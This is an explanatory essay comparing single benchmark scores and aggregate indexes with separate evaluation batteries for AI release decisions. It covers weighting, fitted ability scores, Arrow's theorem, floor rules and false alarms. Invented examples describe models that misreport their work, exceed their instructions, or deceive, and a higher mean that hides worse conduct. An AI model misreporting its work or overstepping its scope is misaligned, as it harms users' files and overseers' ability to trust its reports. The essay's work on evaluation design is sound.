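# One benchmark score or many evaluations: which better informs the release of an AI model

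## What a release decision needs to know

After training a new model, an AI developer has to decide whether to let other people use it, and on what terms. It tests the model first, and the people making the decision receive the results in two forms. One is a summary figure, which is either the model's score on a well-known benchmark or a single number that combines its scores on many. The other is a set of separate findings, such as how well the model writes software, how much it could help someone make a weapon, and how easily a user can persuade it to do things it would normally refuse. A summary figure is quick to read and puts every model on one scale. Separate findings take more work to produce and longer to understand, and they sometimes conflict. Whether they are worth the extra work depends on the options the developer is choosing between.

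### The options

A developer usually has more options than releasing a model or withholding it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, gated access, and hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own machines and users only send it requests. A developer can also halt a release or recall a model already on the market.

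The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, covers a similar range. Developers can sign it as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission notes. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they withhold the model, restrict its use or withdraw it, then add safeguards and assess it again. They can also release a model in stages, starting with vetted users and adding more as monitoring results come in, without initially letting the public download its parameters (the learned numbers that make it up). A release decision is therefore a choice to release a model, release it with restrictions or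 in stages, delay it, or withhold it.

Release options differ in how well a developer can correct a mistake. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can tighten a filter or switch the model off the week after launch. Once other people have downloaded the parameters, it can't do either to their copies. Evidence that would justify a trial with a few hundred vetted users may therefore be far too weak to justify publishing the parameters. Even when some release is certain, a test can be worth running if the result helps the developer choose between two kinds of restricted release.

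### Ability, tendency and safeguards

An evaluation is any procedure that tests an AI model and yields a result, from a written exam to a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing models. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of International Math Olympiad problems, where a system that solves 15 of 20 scores 75%. An aggregate index is one number computed from several benchmarks, such as the plain average of a mathematics, a coding and a science score. A battery is a set of different evaluations whose results stay separate, such as those three scores alongside the results of a test for deception and a test of the model's refusals.

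A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, for example by giving it a program with a known security flaw and seeing whether it can break in. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the philosophical account behind this definition, that a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model can therefore have an ability and fail to show it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) that developers look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability before they add guardrails, using further training, careful prompting and extra software. Developers often don't reach that limit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools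 than its later users will have, so a low score can result from a weak test as easily as from a weak model.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. For example, one could give a coding agent a job confined to a single folder and count how often it changes files elsewhere. Deception needs a propensity test as well as a capability test, because how well a model can deceive doesn't determine how often it does. The lists of risk sources attached to the Code include both the ability to deceive, as a capability, and the tendency to use that ability harmfully, as a propensity. The Forum's taxonomy has no category for propensities, although its general definition of a safety evaluation mentions behaviours, so a developer that used the taxonomy as a checklist could miss propensities.

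A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring work. Testers might pose as ordinary users and try to get instructions for making a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum sees this kind of test as the one that guides deployment decisions, and advises developers to repeat it whenever they retrain the model, give it a new tool or build it into a larger system.

The answers depend on one another. Unreliable refusals matter little if the model couldn't help someone make a weapon, but a great deal if it could. Even then, the developer might still offer the model to vetted users. Filters that screen users' requests, however well they work, will do little if the problem is that the model itself oversteps its instructions.

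General scores can legitimately inform a release decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common practice of comparing a new model's scores with those of models already assessed to infer its relative risk. Signatories of the Code may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and so take on lighter duties, if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks of both general ability and the ability behind the particular risk. They must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, and know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A low general score can therefore help to close an inquiry into a weaker model, but it helps much less when a developer's new model is its strongest yet, which is when the decision is hard.

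### Three comparisons

The claim that many tests are more informative than one can mean three things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim that many evaluations are better than one score can mean that the separate results of several evaluations are better than their average. Suppose a developer runs six evaluations, and the people deciding on the release see either all six results or only the mean. The six results hold at least as much information, because people can calculate the mean from them but can't recover them from the mean. The open questions are whether the detail lost in averaging matters to the decision, and whether people handle six numbers as well as one.

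The claim that many evaluations are better than one can also mean that a battery is better than a single benchmark outside it. In that case, the battery is not automatically more informative. Six old school exams may be less informative about a coding assistant than one realistic test on the kind of software its buyers maintain.

The claim that many evaluations are better than one can also mean that several short evaluations are better than one long test that takes the same staff and computing time. The long test has less chance error because it has more questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that a larger pool of questions gives a more precise estimate of how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. But a larger pool does not ensure that the questions measure the property the developer cares about.

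A release team mostly has to compare options that take equal resources. It usually has the general scores already and limited time before launch, so it must decide whether to use the next week for more of the same kind of evaluation or for something different. The comparison between a battery of evaluations and its average comes later, when someone has to present the results. Comparing a battery with an unrelated benchmark is more often a task for researchers, or for a customer choosing which published figure to trust.

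### What counts as better information

One set of results informs a release decision better than another if it would correct more mistakes and so lead to the right decision more often. A result is useless, however accurate, if the decision would be the same whichever way the result came out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about evaluations for extreme risks, whose value depends on whether their findings influence deployment and the safeguards around it.

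Counting how often release decisions are right is not enough, because the two kinds of error are not equally bad. In an invented example, a developer would by default release each of 100 models, ten of which would do serious harm. A test flags eight of those ten and nine of the 90 sound models. If the developer holds back every flagged model, it makes 11 errors: two harmful releases and nine needless delays. Without the test, it would have made ten errors, all harmful releases. By a simple count, using the test made the decisions slightly worse. But if one harmful release is as bad as 20 needless delays, the weighted total falls from 200 to 49, and using the test made the decisions much better. Anyone who claims that a test improves release decisions is therefore assuming some relative weight for the two errors, usually without saying so.

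A conclusion also needs more support the further it goes beyond what the test measured. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two conclusions from a high Olympiad score. Concluding that the system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra takes little further evidence, but concluding that it reasons at the level of a human expert takes much more. The claim that a model is safe to release goes further still, since it concerns what strangers will do with the model as well as what the model can do.

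### Incremental validity

A release team that already has an index needs to know how much a further test adds to it, rather than how good the test is on its own. Psychologists who study selection exams call this incremental validity, meaning how much a new test improves the prediction of some outcome beyond what existing measures allow. The usual measure of prediction is R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a set of predictors accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Incremental validity is R² with the new test minus R² without it.

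With two predictors, three correlations fix the answer. Let $r_1$ be the correlation of the index with the outcome, $r_2$ the correlation of the new test with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ the correlation of index and test with each other. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

The index alone gives $r_1^2$, so the gain from the test is

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_2 - r_1 r_{12})^2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

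Suppose, with invented figures, that an index correlates 0.5 with the outcome, say the rate of serious complaints after launch, and a further test correlates 0.4 with it. The index alone gives an R² of 0.25. What the test adds depends on its overlap with the index:

| Correlation of index and test | R² with both | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
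| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 |

The test is the same in every row and predicts the outcome equally well on its own. At an overlap of 0.8, it adds nothing to the index, because $r_1 r_{12}$ is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, exactly the test's own correlation with the outcome. A weaker test can easily be more useful. One that correlates only 0.2 with the outcome, but not at all with the index, adds 0.04, more than the test in the table adds at an overlap of 0.5. How much real benchmarks overlap is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over single scores depends on the answer.

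The same arithmetic can compare lengthening the index with adding a different test at the same cost. If the index has a reliability of 0.8, two versions of it built from fresh questions of the same kind would correlate at 0.8. Doubling its length would raise the reliability to about 0.89 by the standard formula, and its R² from 0.25 to about 0.28. Adding a different test that costs the same as that doubling would give a higher R² if the test's overlap with the index is 0.2 (0.34 against 0.28), but a lower one if the overlap is 0.8 (0.25 against 0.28). Even an endlessly long version of the index would only reach an R² of about 0.31. So neither lengthening the index nor adding a different test is better in general.

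R² measures prediction across the whole range of models, but a release decision usually depends on whether a model crosses a single threshold. Fitted R² also tends to be too high in small samples. With only ten models and an index that gives an R² of 0.25, adding a column of random numbers would raise the fitted R² by about 0.09 on average, as much as the useful test in the second row of the table appears to add. Anyone who reports such a gain from a handful of models should show that it holds for models left out of the calculation.

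### An outcome to predict

All of this depends on having an outcome to correlate the tests with. For everyday usefulness there often is one. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a benchmark for coding assistants, which should predict how useful an assistant is in developers' actual work over time, but adds that a trustworthy outside measure of this kind is often missing. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) lists six properties that evidence about an AI system needs before anyone can evaluate the system. Two of them apply directly here: evaluators must be able to observe the outcomes relevant to the decision, and to separate the AI system's effect on those outcomes from other causes. A firm can log how often its staff override a model's advice, but it is much harder to establish that a model made the difference in a particular cyberattack.

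Researchers can seldom observe the outcome when a harm is rare and severe. Ziosi and colleagues describe the historical data as sparse or absent, particularly for risks of low probability and high severity, and mention structured expert judgement as a possible substitute whose limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. If no model has yet caused a given catastrophe, the outcome is zero for every model, and a correlation with it is undefined. Release decisions also limit the evidence. A developer that withholds a model because of a bad result never learns whether the model would have done harm, and one that adds a safeguard and then sees no harm cannot easily tell whether the safeguard worked or there was never any danger. Researchers can instead count stand-ins, such as attacks that succeed after launch, reported incidents and near misses, but how closely any of them tracks the rare disaster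 is a matter of judgement.

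## How many tests become one number, and what is lost

Two organisations publish a general score for each major language model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, takes a weighted average of test results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a large table of results with many gaps to estimate the level of ability that would explain each model's scores. The two methods discard different information.

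### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests for its Intelligence Index, puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplies it by a fixed weight. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, uses nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | What the model works on | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects that span several weeks | 15% |
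| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions: accuracy (10%) and not inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
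| | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% |

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the category scores for Mistral Large 4: 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Their average is 26.05, and the published overall score is 26.0. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same overall score, although it would score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

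The weights in the table don't fully determine how much each test counts, because the spread of the scores matters too. If every model scores 95 on a test, the test's weight has no effect on the ranking. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis has to choose the spread itself. Much of the grading compares two models' work on the same task, and the wins and losses produce an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. Because the test has a weight of 15%, a lead of 200 Elo points is worth 1.5 points on the index. Dividing by 4,000 instead would halve that without changing the weight.

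Little of the index measures conduct. One part is the 5% for not inventing answers. Another is AutomationBench-AA, where a model gets nothing for a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that it had to leave intact. Good work elsewhere in the index can still make up for these violations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this test in September 2026, which at a weight of 5% comes to 3.4 index points. If it had broken a guardrail in every task, it would have lost those 3.4 points, and a gain of 14 points across the coding tests would have restored them. None of the nine tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Safety Index for that in December 2026.

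### A fitted ability score

A plain average is only fair if every model has taken every test, which is rarely true of models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. They give each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

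$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%, but a model four units above the difficulty already scores 98%, and a fifth unit adds only one point, which is how the formula represents saturation. The slope reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of ability.

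Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities and difficulties from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Their program starts all abilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.

An invented example shows how this method can compare models that never took the same test. Let all slopes be 1 and the difficulty of an easy test be 0. Model P took only the easy test and scored 73%, so its ability is 1. Model Q took only a hard test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is still unknown. Model R took both tests. It scored 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is one unit above R's ability, at 3. Q's ability is therefore also 3, two units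 above P's. The formula predicts that Q would score 95% on the easy test and P would score 12% on the hard one.

This comparison depends entirely on R. Suppose R had seen the easy test's questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its real ability would then be 1, which would make the hard test's difficulty 2 and Q's ability 2. Q's lead over P would be half as large, although neither model's results had changed. Real fits have many models in R's position, and Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Even so, Epoch AI notes that a refit may slightly shift a model's overall score when its own data are the same.

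The fit leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Two values therefore have to be fixed by choice, as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which gives

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

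Ho and colleagues list abilities of 1.60 for the original GPT-4, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. These figures give GPT-4 a score of 125. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only when compared with other scores. GPT-4 scored below Sonnet by a quarter of the distance between Sonnet and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number captures everything a model can do. They used a single dimension, the simplest version, to see whether it would be informative. The index leaves out the residual, which is the gap between a model's actual score on a benchmark and the score its ability predicts. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI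 warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field, and it publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

The formula can also give safety tests almost no weight. If strong and weak models do equally well on a test, its slope is close to zero, and a model's result on it barely affects its ability score. If honesty had no connection with general ability, adding an honesty test to such an index would make hardly any difference. A model could become much less honest and keep almost the same score, whereas a plain average would fall at least slightly.

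The two indexes can also rank two models differently. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, but on the ECI Opus scored 159 and Fable 161. Both gaps are small, so a release team shouldn't give either much weight.

### A higher average with worse conduct

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tests an old and a new model on four measures. Honest reporting is the share of tasks after which the model truthfully describes what it did, and staying within scope is the share in which it does nothing beyond what the user asked.

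| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| Science | 78 | 90 | +12 |
| Honest reporting | 92 | 82 | −10 |
| Staying within scope | 94 | 84 | −10 |
| Mean | 86 | 87 | +1 |

Someone who sees only the mean learns that the new model is slightly better, but not that it misreports its work in 18 tasks out of 100, up from 8, and exceeds its instructions in 16, up from 6. The developer might accept these increases in return for better code if a person checks the model's work line by line. They are much harder to justify for an agent that works unattended on customers' files.

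The weights determine whether the index rises. If the two ability tests together have a share $w$ of the weight, and the two conduct tests have the rest, the index changes by $12w - 10(1-w)$, or $22w - 10$. The index rises when $w$ is above about 45% and falls when $w$ is below that. With $w$ at 40% instead of 50%, the same four results would have produced a decline.

### What the separate results add

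An ideal decision-maker can never do worse with the four results than with their mean, because they can still use the results to apply a rule such as "release if the mean is at least 85". The four results lead to better decisions only when two models with the same mean call for different ones. This can happen when the developer sets a minimum score on one test, called a floor rule, such as refusing to release an unattended agent that scores below 90 on staying within scope. The separate results may not matter if the only question is which model to use for homework help in a chat window.

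A fitted score such as the ECI also depends on other models' results, because the fit uses them to estimate how hard each benchmark is. A developer that has only its own model's scores can't calculate the index, and may not know whether 40% on an unfamiliar test is impressive. The separate scores are guaranteed to be at least as informative as the index only if the developer also has the other models' results.

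In version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, announced in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable scored 52.0%. In AutomationBench-AA, Astra completed 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a guardrail, compared with 32.1% for Fable. Astra also cost less than half as much to run per task. Fable was ahead on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. A buyer or a release team could have good reasons to prefer either model, but the tied score doesn't show these differences.

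Ho and colleagues tested, in one case, whether an index is better than one well-chosen benchmark. They tried to predict a model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task (in human working time) the model can complete, and held back about 40% of the models to check the predictions. Their index, a fitted ability score, reached an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Six benchmarks beat the index, including the mathematics test FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six had data for more than 13 models. The index predicted time horizon better than a typical single benchmark did, and the evidence that a few benchmarks were better still is weak. Time horizon is itself a measure of ability, so the comparison has little bearing on whether a release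 will cause harm.

Unlike the ideal decision-maker, real teams have to pay for every test, have limited time to read the results, and can be misled by chance, especially when tests are short. If each of the four tests above has 100 tasks, chance would typically move the difference between the two models by four or five points on honesty or scope, so a ten-point fall is fairly strong evidence of a real decline. The one-point rise in the mean is well within its chance variation of about 2.4 points, so the separate results are more reliable in this case. With only 25 tasks per test, chance variation doubles, and a ten-point fall could easily be due to chance. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, and treats as a warning any decline that chance would produce one time in 20, the probability of at least one warning is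 64%.

People may also choose the result they like. Even if a model hasn't changed, the best of ten equally noisy results will, on average, show an improvement of about one and a half standard errors, and a developer that wants to launch can announce that one. An index with weights fixed in advance makes this harder. Epoch AI accepts that developers may select flattering figures for their own reports, so it runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. But a developer can still choose between indexes. In July 2026 Anthropic could truthfully have called either Opus 5 or Fable 5 the stronger model, depending on which index it cited.

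### Why no set of weights is neutral

Weights reflect someone's view of what matters. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis gave 34% of its index to tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, "to further emphasize agentic tasks". It has since gone back to four equal weights. Ignoring the size of the scores and combining only the order in which each test ranks the models, to avoid such judgements, has its own problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a small set of reasonable conditions all at once.

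Arrow's theorem is about elections, but it carries over if each test counts as a voter and each model as a candidate. It lists five requirements for a method of combining rankings:

- It works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent overall ranking.
- If every test puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the outcome.
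- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models are in the list.

With at least two tests and three models, no method meets all five. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the failures with published results for 23 language models on 57 school and university subjects. In one subject, formal logic, three models were ranked by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of three measures for one that produced a cycle, and found one in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, not that a typical set of measures has one.

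Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks the last requirement. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind those two models. Similar additions changed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

An average of scores doesn't have this problem. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, added models one at a time to the leaderboards of two language benchmarks and checked whether the order of an existing pair changed. It never changed with the ordinary mean, but with average ranks it changed about eight times per run on one leaderboard and five on the other. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the size of the differences between scores. Using those sizes requires assuming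 that a point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another. Rofin and colleagues question whether a good result on one task should make up for a poor one elsewhere. In the invented mean of 87, each point gained in coding ability makes up for a point lost in honesty.

In both published indexes, a model's score can depend on the other models it is compared with. An Elo rating depends on which models the judges compare, so Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it enters the index. The ECI is fitted to all models jointly, so adding a model could in principle reverse the order of two others with nearly equal scores.

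Gordienko and colleagues credit Zhang and Hardt (2024) with using Arrow's theorem to identify a trade-off between the diversity of tests and the stability of the combined ranking. If all tests rank the models identically, every sensible method returns that ranking and adding a model can't reorder the others, but one test would have been enough. Tests that disagree add information, but their disagreement also allows a new model or a small change of method to reorder the existing models. A very stable ranking may therefore mean only that its tests all measure the same thing.

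*Beyond Arrow* avoids the theorem by dropping the first requirement. Measures of real models don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings, because accuracy, speed and cost are related in regular ways. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be lined up, say from small and fast to large and accurate, so that every measure ranks models highest at one point on the line and lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues prove the same for two other regular patterns. The first pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, or 41%. An index designer can check for it before combining measures, but can't assume it will hold.

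The theorem has limited relevance to a release decision, because a developer can see that its new agent exceeds its instructions too often without ranking every model on the market. The theorem does apply when the developer argues from a ranking, for instance that a new model needs lighter checks because it ranks below one already on sale.

### Near-identical tests

The designer of an unweighted average still sets its weights by choosing which tests to include. Adding a near-copy of an existing test can change the result even though the developer learns almost nothing new about either model. If the developer in the invented example adds a near-copy of the coding test, the means become 84.8 for the old model and 88 for the new one, and the new model's lead grows from one point to 3.2. If the developer adds a near-copy of the scope test instead, the old model leads by 87.6 to 86.4.

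A simple correction is to group similar tests and give each group the same total weight, an option in Rofin and colleagues' framework. The four categories of the Artificial Analysis index do something similar. However, grouping doesn't correct for similarity between tests in different groups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have models complete tasks at a command line, but one belongs to coding and the other to science, so they don't share a single group's weight and together make up a quarter of the index.

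In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) propose a correction based on the distance between tests. The designer chooses how to measure that distance, and a formula then makes tests that are close together share weight. Every test keeps some weight, a small change to a test changes its weight only slightly, and adding a near-copy takes weight only from nearby tests. In the invented example, the two identical coding tests would get 12.5% each and the other three tests 25% each, which restores the means of 86 and 87.

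Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the designer to choose how to measure the distance between tests. One natural choice, calling two tests close if past models' results on them rose and fell together, can fail when a new model breaks the pattern. Suppose honesty and coding had improved together in every model so far. The formula would treat the honesty test as a partial copy and reduce its weight, even if the two results diverged in the next model. A designer who based the distance on what the tests are meant to measure would keep them separate. The fitted ability score does not correct for copies either, since each one adds its own squared errors to the total that the program minimises.

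### The same models on a new version

Index designers have to change their tests because models outgrow them. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated. The company published eight numbered versions between June and November 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 in July, then 63 in August after Artificial Analysis changed some of its automatic graders and updated one of the tests. In September it scored 51 on version 4.3, although the model had not got worse. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a similar drop in the highest score, from 73 to 50, when version 4.0 arrived in January 2026.

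Revisions can change the gaps between models' scores, so a reader can't always correct for them by adjusting every score by the same amount. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3 but were eight points apart on version 5, released at the end of October. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a score of 59 for Google's model, two points ahead of Astra and ten ahead of Fable, which puts Astra at 57 and Fable at 49.

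Different model settings probably don't explain the gap, since both sets of results carry the same labels, "max" for Astra and "max with fallback" for Fable. But the tests changed a great deal. According to the company's changelog, three tests new to the index make up 40% of version 5, and revised editions of two others make up another 25%. SciCode, on which Fable had been ahead, was removed. Astra had the best results of any model on Terminal-Bench-Science and the new edition of CritPt, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Those two tests now carry a quarter of the weight. These changes favour Astra, though it is unclear how many of the eight points each one accounts for.

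Each version is a correct average of its own tests. But suppose a developer's policy required a full risk assessment for any model scoring more than five points above the last one it had assessed. For models like Astra and Fable, the policy would require the assessment under version 5 but not under version 4.3. Such a policy has to name the version, and the developer has to retest the older model whenever the version changes.

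Alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, modelled on Epoch AI's method, to track models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale. This makes comparisons over time easier, but old values shift slightly with each refit. Results from individual tests remain comparable for longer, as long as the tests stay the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is in both versions of the Intelligence Index, and Astra's seven-point lead over Fable on it in September did not depend on which other tests went into the average.

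## Rules for deciding on several tests at once

A developer that keeps its test results separate still has to make one release decision, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same results. Under a compensatory rule, such as "release if the mean is at least 85," a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. Both models in the four-score example pass this rule, with means of 86 and 87. Under a floor rule, a model has to reach a minimum score on each of several tests. If the floor is 90 for both honest reporting and staying within scope, the old model passes with 92 and 94, and the new one fails with 82 and 84.

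### When to average and when to set a floor

Averaging suits gains that people would willingly trade against each other. A firm that wants a model for drafting reports may accept weaker mathematics in return for better prose, and a weighted mean sets how much better the prose must be to make up for the weaker mathematics. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that compare countries, points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, although in an average they work as trade-offs. Even if honesty has a weight of 25%, higher scores on other tests can therefore make up for a low honesty score.

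Floors suit harms that good results on other tests can't offset. If an agent deletes someone's files, its skill at physics doesn't make up for that person's loss, and the people who benefit from that skill are often different people. The OECD handbook recommends a non-compensatory method when an analyst decides that a gain in one area can't compensate for a loss in another.

The developer has to say which tests have a minimum acceptable score, because replacing the mean with a stricter formula isn't enough. In the four-score example, a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, still puts the new model ahead, by 86.9 to 85.7. Judging each model by its worst score also favours the new model, because its lowest score is 82 (honesty) and the old model's is 78 (science). A worst-score rule can make a large difference in other fields. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite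 Index* (2026), which examines measures of national wellbeing, describes a country with high income and near-zero environmental performance that does well on an average but falls close to the bottom when its weakest result dominates.

Drug regulators also have to choose between one combined measure and several separate ones. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, accepts a single combined outcome, such as "heart attack, stroke or death", when the events matter about equally. If they don't, a drug can improve the combined figure while making the most serious event more common, so the agency also wants to see the result for each event. Similarly, an AI safety score that combines rude replies with help for weapon-makers can improve even if the model helps weapon-makers more often.

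A rule that sets a floor must also say whether a model has to be shown to meet it, or passes unless the data show that it falls short, because chance can put a score on the wrong side of the floor. With 100 tasks, a model that truly stays within scope 92% of the time will score below 90 about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate is 88% will score 90 or more about 33% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses both standards when it tests changes to its product. For some measures, a team must show that the change has not made things worse by more than a set margin. For others, the change goes ahead unless the data show a decline.

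The new model fails the floor of 90 under either standard. The old model passes if the developer must show that a model is below 90 before rejecting it. It fails if the developer must show that a model is above 90 before releasing it, since a score of 92 or 94 on 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate of 90. For a model with a true rate of 92%, the developer would need about 1,300 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 90%. The number of tests needed grows quickly for severe events. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that many teams tolerate catastrophic failures only in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk scenarios. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

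### False alarms

If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 falls to about 5%.

The correction makes real declines harder to detect. At a 5% significance level, a test gives a warning when the score falls by more than 1.64 standard errors, but at 0.25% the fall has to exceed 2.81. If the model's true score has dropped by three standard errors, the uncorrected test gives a warning 91% of the time and the corrected one 58% of the time.

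A developer can do better by keeping the 5% threshold and repeating, with fresh questions, only the tests that gave a warning. It acts if the repeat also gives a warning. The false-alarm rate per test is again 0.25% (5% of 5%), but the developer now detects the three-standard-error decline 83% of the time. For a harmless model, this adds an average of one test run for every 20. The developer has to set this procedure in advance, because if it can repeat a failed test until the model passes, almost any model will pass eventually.

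Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues that only results that could each justify a launch on their own need correction for multiple testing. With two such measures and ten guardrails that must all hold, the significance threshold for each of the two measures is 2.5% (5% divided by two), not 0.4% (5% divided by 12). An extra guardrail can only prevent launches, so it can't make a mistaken launch more likely. Similarly, an AI developer would correct its coding and science results if an improvement in either were reason enough to launch, but would not correct the results for its safety floors.

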